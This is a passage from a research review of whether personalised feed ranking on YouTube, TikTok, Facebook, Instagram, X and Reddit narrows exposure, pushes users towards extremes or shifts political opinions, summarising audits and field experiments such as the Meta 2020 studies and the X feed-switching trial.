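| Explanation | Extra viewing under the old ranking | Choices from the common menu |
|---|---|---|
| Changed taste | Continues | More gossip |
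| Habit | Continues | No difference |
| Better-served existing taste | Stops | No difference |

More than one explanation may be true, and the same design can measure how much each contributes. If people who had seen extra gossip watched 10 more minutes of it a day under the updated ranking but 4 more under the old copy, the software's learning would account for 6 of the 10 minutes.

Another way to check how much use comes from habit would be to interrupt it. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a randomised trial with 269 Danish teenagers, adds a pause when they open social media apps, so that they have to choose to go in. This pause should reduce habitual use more than use that comes from a strong liking for the videos.

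The hardest case to identify is one in which the woman would always have enjoyed gossip but didn't know it until she tried it. She would choose more of it from the menu, just as she would if her taste had changed. To test for this, the researchers could show some people in the comparison group a few gossip videos before they saw the menu. If those people then chose as much gossip as the people who had watched it for a month, the long exposure added little beyond a brief trial. This test wouldn't be conclusive, because even a few videos might create a taste for gossip.

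None of the experiments so far combines these steps. Spotify kept its podcast suggestions fixed, so the shelf itself could not adapt to users' reactions, but the experiment lasted only two weeks and few people tried a podcast. The sleep-reminder experiment found lasting effects but had no group that returned to the old ranking. Its conversion rates can't substitute for such a group, because the software was choosing different videos for the two groups. Netflix already keeps some subscribers on a frozen recommender for weeks at a time to measure its own progress, so a large platform can carry out the most demanding part of the design.

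## Whether personalised ranking creates filter bubbles

The activist Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book and TED talk. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), he described it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters build for each user. He objected that users don't decide what gets in and can't see what the filters leave out. In a radio interview (WNYC Studios, *The Filter Bubble*), he gave the example of two people who searched for BP during the oil spill. One saw information about the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other saw tips about BP shares.

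According to the web page *Filter bubble*, Pariser later said he worried that partisans would hear only from their own side and that some people would see nothing about public affairs.

To test the filter-bubble claim, researchers need to ask separately whether ranking narrows what people see beyond what they would have chosen themselves, whether it shows them more extreme material over time, and whether either effect changes their opinions, because a feed could do one without the others.

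### Separating the ranking from the user

Researchers often start with records of people's browsing, which show what they watched but not what the platform offered them. A browser extension can fill that gap by saving what appears on the screen. Platforms' own logs also contain the posts a user could have seen but didn't, though outsiders can rarely access those logs.

Another method uses sock puppets, which are automated accounts that mimic users. Researchers train each account by having it watch, say, conservative videos, and then record what the platform recommends. They control the account's whole history, but they must also write a rule for what it does next. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that most of the studies it covered hadn't considered personalisation. Many followed recommendations at random from a starting video.

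Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out a problem with both methods. Suppose an account that follows every recommendation ends up watching very partisan videos. The recommender is to blame only if the same user would have watched less partisan ones without it. Their solution is to give several bots an identical history, copied from a real person. One bot then continues with the videos that person went on to watch, while the others follow YouTube's recommendations. The difference is

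preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos.

If the videos a user watches average 0.20 on a scale where higher numbers are further right, and the recommended ones average 0.08, the user's preference is the difference, 0.12. This user's viewing is further right than it would have been from following YouTube's recommendations alone. A negative figure would mean the recommendations were further right than the user's own viewing.

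### Narrowing beyond people's own choices

Pariser's BP example came from web search, where the evidence for filter bubbles is weak. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to save the results Google showed to 276 Americans around the 2018 election and 459 in 2020. They scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table shows the gap between the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

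| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Opened from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in search results was only slightly larger than the difference between the Washington Post and the New York Times, and people's demographics and search terms explained much of it. But search is a favourable case for the platform, because users choose the topic by typing a query, whereas in a feed the platform chooses the topic too.

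On Facebook, whether ranking appears to create filter bubbles depends partly on how researchers measure them. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, studied 10.1 million American users and found that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than ranking did. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, used data on 208 million Americans during the 2020 election. They compared the political news that people could have seen in their feeds with what they saw and what they engaged with. The news for liberals and conservatives was largely separate, and the separation increased at each step. Conservatives alone consumed a substantial part of the available news, with no liberal equivalent, and that part contained most of the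 stories that Meta's fact-checkers had identified as misinformation.

Those results are for whole websites, which can hide differences between articles. If liberals read a newspaper's liberal columns and conservatives read its conservative ones, the newspaper seems to have a mixed audience even though no column does. Messing (2023), in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, noted that when the researchers counted individual web pages instead, segregation was higher overall but about the same before and after ranking. In their published reply, González-Bailón and Lazer said that the average hid opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in posts from individual users and from Facebook pages, but greatly reduced it in posts from groups. It also increased segregation among people strongly interested in politics.

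Neither way of counting captures everything Facebook's software does. Facebook also recommends friends, pages and groups, which affects which posts are available to rank.

*Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) gives clearer evidence that personalisation can narrow what people engage with. Moehring studied Reddit's largest politics community, where a simple formula ordered the posts. Two posts swap places when one's score overtakes the other's, so he could compare posts with nearly equal scores but different positions. Moving from second place to first brought a post 43.6% more comments. He used this result and each user's past comments to simulate a feed that put the top 25 posts in the order most likely to make that user comment.

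Under the personalised ranking, 71.4% of users commented on a less politically diverse set of publishers. The change was small, with the average share of a user's comments that went to their most-used part of the political spectrum rising from 29.0% to 31.2%. The average share going to credible publishers stayed at 79.0%, but the share fell for 41.3% of users. It fell most for those who already favoured less credible publishers, in some cases by more than ten percentage points. Moehring also finds, in a 2024 version of the paper, that personalisation widens differences in credibility.

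The personalisation that causes this narrowing would add little engagement on Reddit. In the simulation, ranking posts by the average user's likelihood of commenting raised comments by 20.8% without reducing diversity, and personalising the order brought the increase only to 22.8%. The simulation assumed that people's tastes stay fixed, so its results exclude any effect of the new feed on tastes. In the Spotify experiment, personalisation likewise narrowed the range of podcasts that individuals played.

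### Drift towards extremes

A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations that become more extreme as the user follows them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked for rabbit holes on YouTube using 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many people who watched far-right channels. Four bots played the first 60 videos of each history. The first bot then played the person's next 60 videos, the second kept choosing the top video in the sidebar, the third chose random videos from the sidebar, and the fourth chose random videos from the homepage.

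The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan on average than those the real users had watched. The gap was small for centrists and large for heavy viewers of far-right material. Other things being equal, 30 far-right videos in the first half of a history added 0.06–0.09 to the gap, or about one standard deviation of the partisanship score. The gap barely changed over the 60 videos. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right videos to moderate ones, and the sidebar stopped recommending far-right material after 30 to 40 videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 videos.

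This is good evidence that viewers who let YouTube choose will not usually end up watching extremist videos. It is less informative about people who pick from the list of recommendations. If one recommendation in thirty is far-right, a bot that chooses at random will rarely watch it, but a person looking for such videos can click on one every time. The real users' histories also included videos that YouTube had recommended, and earlier recommendations may have influenced their tastes, but the formula counts all of this as the users' preference.

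The study also can't show what YouTube did before 2019, when it changed its algorithm and said it had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Later research suggests that any remaining drift is slight. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, analysed transcripts and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations. They also cite an audit by Haroon and colleagues, which found a small increase in extremity along chains of recommendations.

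Two audits of TikTok found strong personalisation but no simple progression towards extreme content. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 week-long trials with new accounts. Most accounts watched up to 400 videos supporting one party before the researchers recorded what TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts were more than twice as likely to get attacks on their own party (14.2% against 5.8%).

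Recommendations became more one-sided over the study's 27 weeks, but each week's accounts were new, so the change was in what TikTok showed new accounts as the election approached. Within a single week, political content jumped after the training videos and then declined, but stayed above the level untrained accounts received.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) followed individual accounts for up to 15 days. Each account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that a language model classified as matching its assigned interest, and skipped the rest. Some accounts began with a single contested topic but also watched cookery videos when TikTok offered them. For each contested topic, the table shows the total number of videos on that topic that its eight assigned accounts received.

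| Topic | Videos received |
|---|---|
| American politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

In the TikTok audit, political videos soon made up 60–80% of the feed for accounts interested in politics. Most of these videos matched the account's own side, and the mix didn't drift towards either side over time. Among the other topics, cookery gradually came to dominate. This is closer to Pariser's worry about public affairs disappearing from view than to his worry about partisanship, although a shortage of videos on some topics may have contributed. The accounts skipped everything outside their assigned interests, so the audit can't separate TikTok's effect on the narrowing from the effect of that skipping.

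A feed can also favour extreme material without anyone's views changing. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2025) models a list of news articles that rise as people click on them. A click adds 1 point to an article's popularity, or 1 + η points if the reader also likes or shares it. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers have separate rankings. A click counts in full in the ranking for the reader's own group and is multiplied by (1 − λ) in the other two, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of personalisation.

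The researchers first showed 432 people articles in random order. People tended to click on articles from their own side and on those near the top of the list. Those with the strongest views liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. If η is 100, a reader who likes or shares half of the articles they open adds 51 points per click on average, while one who likes or shares 35% adds 36. Readers with strong views therefore have more influence on what others see. Full personalisation (λ = 1) removes the influence of clicks from the other groups, which would otherwise pull the ranking back towards the centre.

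D'Ignazi and colleagues then tested this with 1,534 people, whose clicks updated the rankings as the experiment went on. They compared a shared ranking based only on clicks with a fully personalised one that used η = 100. Under the personalised ranking, left- and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side, and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly.

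The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes and shares at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. In simulations, personalisation was the main cause of the growing distance between left and right, while rewarding likes and shares favoured extreme articles. "Extreme" is a broad label here, because it includes outlets that the website Ground News classes simply as Left or Right. The experiment shows that ranking can change what people read within a few hundred visits, but it measured only their behaviour.

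### Whether narrower recommendations change opinions

Liu and colleagues measured opinions directly in four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people used a website resembling YouTube, where they first watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video they chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Half the participants got balanced lists, with two videos from each side. The others got slanted lists, with three videos from the same side as the one they had just watched and one from the other. Surveys measured their views a week before and immediately afterwards.

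With slanted lists, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than they did with balanced lists, and conservatives chose conservative videos 12 points more often. But almost none of the effects on policy views, trust in the media or affective polarisation differed detectably from zero. The exceptions were two small conservative shifts in one study, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment, which assigned some people increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage, also found little sign of polarisation.

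The slanted lists were a weaker treatment than they seem. Each list depended only on the previous video, so anyone who picked the one opposing video reversed the slant of the next list. A person choosing at random would have watched about 12 percentage points more from the starting side, or roughly half a video over four choices. A feed based on months of viewing would be harder to reverse.

The first video mattered more than the ranking. Among moderates, starting with a liberal video rather than a conservative one shifted policy views by as much as two or three times the smallest ranking effect the studies could reliably detect. This suggests that videos can persuade people, but that the slanted ranking changed too few of the videos in one session to have much effect.

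Sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for such research but very short compared with years of using YouTube. Liu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges made the news those users watched more balanced but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. A modest change in what people watch may do little to change settled political views, at least over the periods researchers have tested.

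### Why the studies disagree

Platforms differ in how much users choose what they see. People type their own searches into Google, and many reach YouTube videos through subscriptions or links from other sites. TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so Ibrahim and colleagues argue that its partisan imbalance is less likely to come from users' choices. They couldn't establish the cause, though. Eight of the twelve Democratic channels they used for training belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones were mostly independent creators, and TikTok may have responded to that difference.

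Ibrahim and colleagues found that TikTok's recommendations skewed Republican during the 2024 US presidential campaign. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues trained four accounts equally on both sides of American politics, and TikTok recommended mostly videos opposing the right. Both results may reflect what was popular at the time.

Sock puppets add variation because they are usually new accounts with unnaturally consistent habits. On YouTube, Brown and colleagues had real people log in to their own accounts and follow set rules, and found that recommendations leaned slightly to the right of centre. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 newly created accounts, reached the opposite conclusion. The two studies also measured political slant differently, so the conflict may come from the accounts, the measures or both.

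Averages can also hide effects on a small number of heavy users. Only 1.12% of the YouTube histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled were mostly far-right, so they deliberately selected many of these. In the Google study, about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of visits to unreliable news sites. The opinion experiments had too few such users to study separately. If slanted recommendations moved 2% of people by 0.3 on Liu and colleagues' policy scale, the average would move by only 0.006, well below the 0.02 to 0.04 that their experiments could reliably detect.

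## Political effects of switching the ranking algorithm off or on

Short, single-session experiments can't show how months of ranked feeds affect political opinions. Experiments that change real users' feeds for weeks come closer. Turning off the ranking on Facebook, Instagram or X had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes, but turning it on for X users moved some of their opinions to the right.

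### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with 17 academics on experiments around the 2020 American presidential election. The company paid for the research, but the academics had the final say over the text and Meta could not block publication. Three of the experiments changed the feeds of consenting adults from 24 September to 23 December.

In the first experiment, Andrew Guess of Princeton and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). In the second, the same team removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. In the third, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues demoted everything from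 friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning, including nonpolitical posts.

All three experiments changed what people saw. The table combines Nyhan and colleagues' figures with those in two summaries of the other experiments: the researchers' own press release (Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*) and Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

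| Facebook outcome | Ordinary feed | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of posts from opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources, relative to ordinary feed | – | +69% | −31% | −28% |
| Time spent, relative to ordinary feed | – | −21% | −5% | No significant change |

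The chronological feed had 43% fewer uncivil posts, but 15% more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Removing reshares cut political news by more than half. The ordinary group spent 73% more time than the average monthly user, and the chronological group spent 37% more, so the chronological group spent 21% less time than the ordinary group, the drop of about a fifth mentioned earlier. Prithvi Iyer's summary gives the fall as 73%, apparently by misreading the ordinary group's figure.

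The treated groups' attitudes hardly differed from the control groups'. In all three experiments the effect on affective polarisation was smaller than 0.03 s.d., which was also roughly the margin of error. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight main outcomes, including extreme views and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on each. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as strong partisans and people whose feeds had been especially one-sided, and none of their 272 estimates was statistically significant. Removing reshares had the clearest effect on knowledge of the news, lowering it by 0.07 s.d. Guess attributes this to more reshared posts coming from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

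In the like-minded experiment, a typical user in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. A typical user in the treated group saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. But people in the treated group were more likely to click on, comment on or share the like-minded posts they did see, which partly made up for the reduction.

A later paper from the same project describes an experiment that removed posts from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that removing these posts for half of nearly 16,000 users cut those users' exposure to such sources by about 70% over three months, but did not affect any of the ten outcomes on either platform. On Facebook, this removed only about three of the 250 posts a user saw each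 day. It did not remove posts from unreliable sources that the fact-checkers had missed.

### How much a null result rules out

An effect of 0.03 s.d. should be judged against how quickly polarisation changes. Cunningham (2023), in a commentary on the Meta experiments, notes that affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 s.d. over 40 years. At that rate, it grows by about 0.003 s.d. in six weeks, which is roughly how long participants had been in the experiments, on average, when surveyed about polarisation. Even if Facebook's ranking had caused all of the growth, an experiment that only stopped it for six weeks would not have detected an effect. To produce a detectable result, the new feed would have had to undo more than a year of earlier growth.

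The experiments also changed only the participants' feeds, while their friends' ranked feeds still influenced what those friends shared with them. Allowing for this and the short duration, among other things, Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, though he says this multiplier is a rough guess. Multiplying an effect of 0.03 s.d. by 20 would give 0.6 s.d., more than half of the 40-year rise.

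He nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise. American polarisation had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest in the demographic groups least likely to use the internet. Polarisation did not consistently increase in other countries that adopted the same platforms. This evidence is about social media as a whole, and most of it predates ranked feeds on Twitter and Instagram. It therefore limits how much of the rise ranking could explain, but does not measure ranking's effect.

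### The emergency changes

The feed used as the comparison differed somewhat from the ordinary one because, around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other harmful material. A leaked memo describes only 12 of them, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Some reduced a post's reach in proportion to the software's estimate of the probability that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post judged 70% likely to be hate speech would lose 70% of its distribution.

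Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate Meta dataset to look for the effect of the emergency changes. After the election, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24%. The paper on chronological feeds had reported 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, without mentioning the emergency changes. Bagchi and colleagues argue that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

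A rough calculation suggests that the changes explain part of that gap. For every 100 posts from untrustworthy sources in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of such posts throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would have had about 78 without them, or 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The changes came mostly in the second half of the experiment, which would make the correction smaller. But false claims may have surged after the election, and if so, the 24% understates the effect of the changes. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

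Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that another ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues think this isn't enough, because the system used for comparison changed during the experiment.

The emergency changes don't explain the null effects on attitudes as easily. They may have made the control group's feeds less polarising than usual, which would have reduced any difference from the chronological group. But the control group had already spent about six weeks with a more typical ranked feed. In the other two experiments, both groups kept the ranked feed and were affected by the changes, so the comparisons remain fair, though they describe Facebook under unusually tight moderation.

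Bagchi and colleagues also point out that a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed until the study ended. This problem affects all research of this kind, because platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register their plans in advance.

### Turning the algorithm on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment without the platform's help. X users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of the feeds for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

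Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once. They compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed, separately for the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed and the 3,759 who had been using the ranked one.

The table gives the results as standardised effects. For political opinions, positive numbers mean a more conservative position.

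| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 s.d. | −0.06 s.d. |
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | +0.11 s.d. | +0.04 s.d. |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 s.d. | 0.00 s.d. |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 s.d. | +0.01 s.d. |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 s.d. | +0.02 s.d. |
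| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 s.d. | 0.00 s.d. |

Except in the last row, every effect of switching the algorithm on is statistically significant, and no effect of switching it off is. The combined index matters most, because testing many opinions separately will produce some differences by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on this index runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the effect could be quite small or nearly twice the central estimate.

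Switching the algorithm on changed opinions about current events without changing which party people supported or how they felt about the other side. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in seven weeks. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

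Switching the algorithm on does seem to have a larger effect than switching it off, although one result being significant and the other not wouldn't establish this by itself. If the two effects were equal and opposite, switching off would have moved the combined index by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.017, and its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.045 either way, which comfortably excludes −0.12. The "off" experiment was also three times as large, so a lack of participants can't explain the absence of a significant effect.

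### What the ranked feed promoted

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Posts from political activists appeared 27% more often, and posts from entertainment accounts 21% more. The average post in the ranked feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

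Conservative posts appeared 20% more often in the ranked feed than in the unranked one, and liberal posts 3% more often. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content Democrats saw, and from 52.4% to 54.2% of what Republicans and independents saw.

These figures don't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months, but he did not endorse Trump until a year later, and the ranked feed had already amplified the right before he bought it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks an algorithm built to maximise engagement may have promoted conservative posts because they were the most engaging at the time. The same kind of ranking might push opinions leftwards in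 another country or on another platform.

In the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), Hodler says he was shocked that the algorithm promoted simplistic statements by activists over high-quality journalism. But the researchers classified posts by political leaning and account type, not quality, so some of the activists' posts may have been well informed and some of the news left out may have been trivial.

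### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, and some followed them. People who had used the ranked feed for years would already have followed such accounts and would keep seeing them after switching, because the chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts.

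The evidence comes from 2,387 participants who shared their usernames. Among those who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made them follow more conservative activists, an increase of 0.18 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts they followed. Switching it off had no significant effect on whom people followed. The researchers also examined what people who had switched to the ranked feed would have seen if they had gone back to the chronological one. Those feeds had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, a difference of 9 percentage points. The ranked feed raised the share of conservative posts by only about 3 points, so whom people follow may matter more than how X orders their posts, though the 9-point estimate is imprecise and could be as low as 2.6.

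A simple model shows why something like this is needed to explain the results. Suppose using a ranked feed for long enough shifts a person's opinions by an amount E, and that each week a fraction r of the remaining distance is left to go. After n weeks, a new user has moved by

E(1 − rⁿ).

A long-time user has already moved by the full E. If switching the algorithm off removed all of its influence, that user would move back by E(1 − rⁿ) in n weeks, as far as the new user moved in the other direction. Slow-changing opinions therefore can't explain the asymmetry by themselves, because they would slow both movements equally.

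Now suppose that a share k of the influence comes through accounts the user followed because of the algorithm. Switching it off leaves these in place, so the long-time user moves back by only

(1 − k)E(1 − rⁿ).

If k is 0.9 and switching the algorithm on has an effect of 0.12 s.d., switching it off has an effect of 0.012 s.d. in the other direction, which is too small for the X experiment to detect. The largest leftward movement compatible with the "off" result is about 0.03 s.d., so on this model at least three-quarters of the effect would have to come from followed accounts, if both groups respond to the feed in the same way. Opinions could also persist for other reasons. Someone who became convinced in 2022 that the investigations into Trump were unfair may go on thinking so without reminders.

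### How well the explanation holds up

The assumption that both groups respond the same way is doubtful because people had chosen their feeds before the experiment. Using the chronological feed required changing a setting, and those who did so were older, more educated, more often white and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. But reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure. For example, people who want control over what they see might choose a chronological feed and also react more strongly to a ranked one. The researchers acknowledge that such differences could contribute to the asymmetry.

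The raw averages for the four groups allow a further check.

| Group | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Follow conservative accounts | Follow activist accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Switched to ranked | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% | 14.4% |
| Stayed on ranked | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Switched to chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% | 11.8% |

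After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held opinions much like those of its long-time users, as one would expect if the feed had earlier shifted the long-time users in the same way. The data on followed accounts fit this explanation less well. Long-time users of the ranked feed followed activists only slightly more than people who had stayed on the chronological feed, and less than those who had just switched. If the algorithm had been introducing long-time users to activists for years, one would expect them to follow activists more than the recent switchers did. Differences between the people in each group may hide the effect, or followed accounts may be only part of the explanation.

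No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again during the experiment. The claim that its influence persists is based on comparing different people, supported by the content of newly switched users' chronological feeds. A direct test would put chronological users on the ranked feed for seven weeks, return a random half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone again some weeks later. Another random group could return to the chronological feed with the newly followed accounts removed. If only that group's opinions moved back, those accounts would be responsible for the lasting effect.

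Other weaknesses matter less. The researchers relied mostly on participants' own reports of using the assigned feed, and 85% said they used it always or most of the time. The figure was 89% among those with the browser extension, whose settings the researchers could see. About a fifth of participants left before the final survey, but at nearly the same rate in both groups. Occasional users would probably be less affected than the active users in the study.

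How far the result applies today is less certain, because it describes one platform in one summer and X has since rebuilt its ranking around a different kind of model. Still, it shows that a ranking algorithm in ordinary use can change political opinions, an effect no earlier field experiment had detected. Researchers who re-ranked feeds themselves have also changed affective polarisation, which X's own algorithm left unchanged.

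### Why switching off is an incomplete test

An "off" experiment measures what happens when long-time users lose the ranked feed. Testing whether the feed influenced them in the first place would require comparing them with similar people who had never used it, and such people are rare on platforms where ranking is the default. When the Meta experiments began, Facebook had been ranking posts for more than a decade, and its users had chosen friends, groups and pages partly from what the software showed them.

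Nyhan and colleagues saw this limitation in their own study. For ethical reasons, they had reduced like-minded content rather than increased it, and they warned that an increase might have a larger effect. They also said that their design couldn't detect effects that had built up over years of using Facebook. As a partial check, they tested whether the results differed for people who had joined more recently, and found no difference. But even recent members had already used the ranked feed, so this check can't replace an experiment on new users.

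The Meta results don't show that Facebook's ranking had an earlier effect. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation for X may not apply to Facebook, where people mostly follow friends and relatives and where political content was only about an eighth of what participants saw in 2020. The null results are good evidence that giving existing users a chronological feed for three months is unlikely to make them noticeably less polarised.

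### Leaving the platform altogether

Deactivation experiments pay people to stop using a platform, which removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. If the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow, deactivation could have political effects where switching to a chronological feed has none. The two deactivation experiments that Gauthier and colleagues cite as support are weaker evidence than they first appear.

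*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised on a combined index, reported higher well-being, and used Facebook less even after the experiment ended. Cunningham points out that much of the 0.16 s.d. fall in polarisation came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook would change the news people see, whether or not it changes their opinions. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. The experiment found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

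The second was part of the Meta project. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate for the six weeks before election day, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first of those weeks. Over the remaining five weeks, the longer deactivation cut the number of days people used the platform by about 83%.

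| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.03 s.d. (not significant) | −0.03 s.d. (not significant) |
| Political participation | −0.17 s.d. | −0.09 s.d. |

Participation fell mostly in activities such as posting about politics and signing online petitions. People were as likely to vote as before. Those who left Facebook recognised fewer true news events (−0.10 s.d.) but may have become slightly better at rejecting misinformation. For example, they were less likely to believe that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots.

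Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Trump, by about as much as if 1.3% of his voters had switched to Joe Biden. This effect just missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues note that it is in the same direction as their own result, since it would mean that using Facebook made people more favourable to Trump. However, the finding is only suggestive, several other results were clear nulls, and leaving Instagram had no such effect.

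Even a clear effect of leaving Facebook would not have isolated the influence of ranking, because leaving also removes advertising, groups, arguments with relatives and news from friends, and people do something else with the time. In the 2020 experiment, people who left spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, and only 1 more on news apps, so some may have replaced one ranked feed with another.

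The effect on well-being is more consistent, though small. In 2022 researchers repeated the Facebook deactivation experiment during the French presidential election and again found slightly higher well-being among those who left. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, their report, combines this result with those of earlier studies and estimates an average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations. On X, switching in either direction between the ranked and chronological feeds had no significant effect on well-being.

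## What happens when feeds are re-ranked for other goals

A platform could replace engagement ranking with a chronological feed, or it could rank posts by something else, such as their appeal to people on both political sides. Researchers have tried several such rankings on real users' feeds, mostly without the platforms' help.

### Changing the order from outside

CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains that real-world experiments on platform features usually need the company's cooperation, which companies rarely give. Researchers can avoid needing it by having participants install a browser extension, a small program that runs in Chrome or a similar browser. When a participant opens X, the platform sends the browser a batch of posts. The extension intercepts the batch and forwards it to the researchers' server, where a language model scores the text of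 each post. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the participant sees what looks like an ordinary feed.

Re-ranking a feed with a browser extension takes up to a few seconds, so researchers give the control group the same delay. Extensions don't work in phone apps, and they can rearrange only the posts the platform has already selected, unless researchers add some from elsewhere.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

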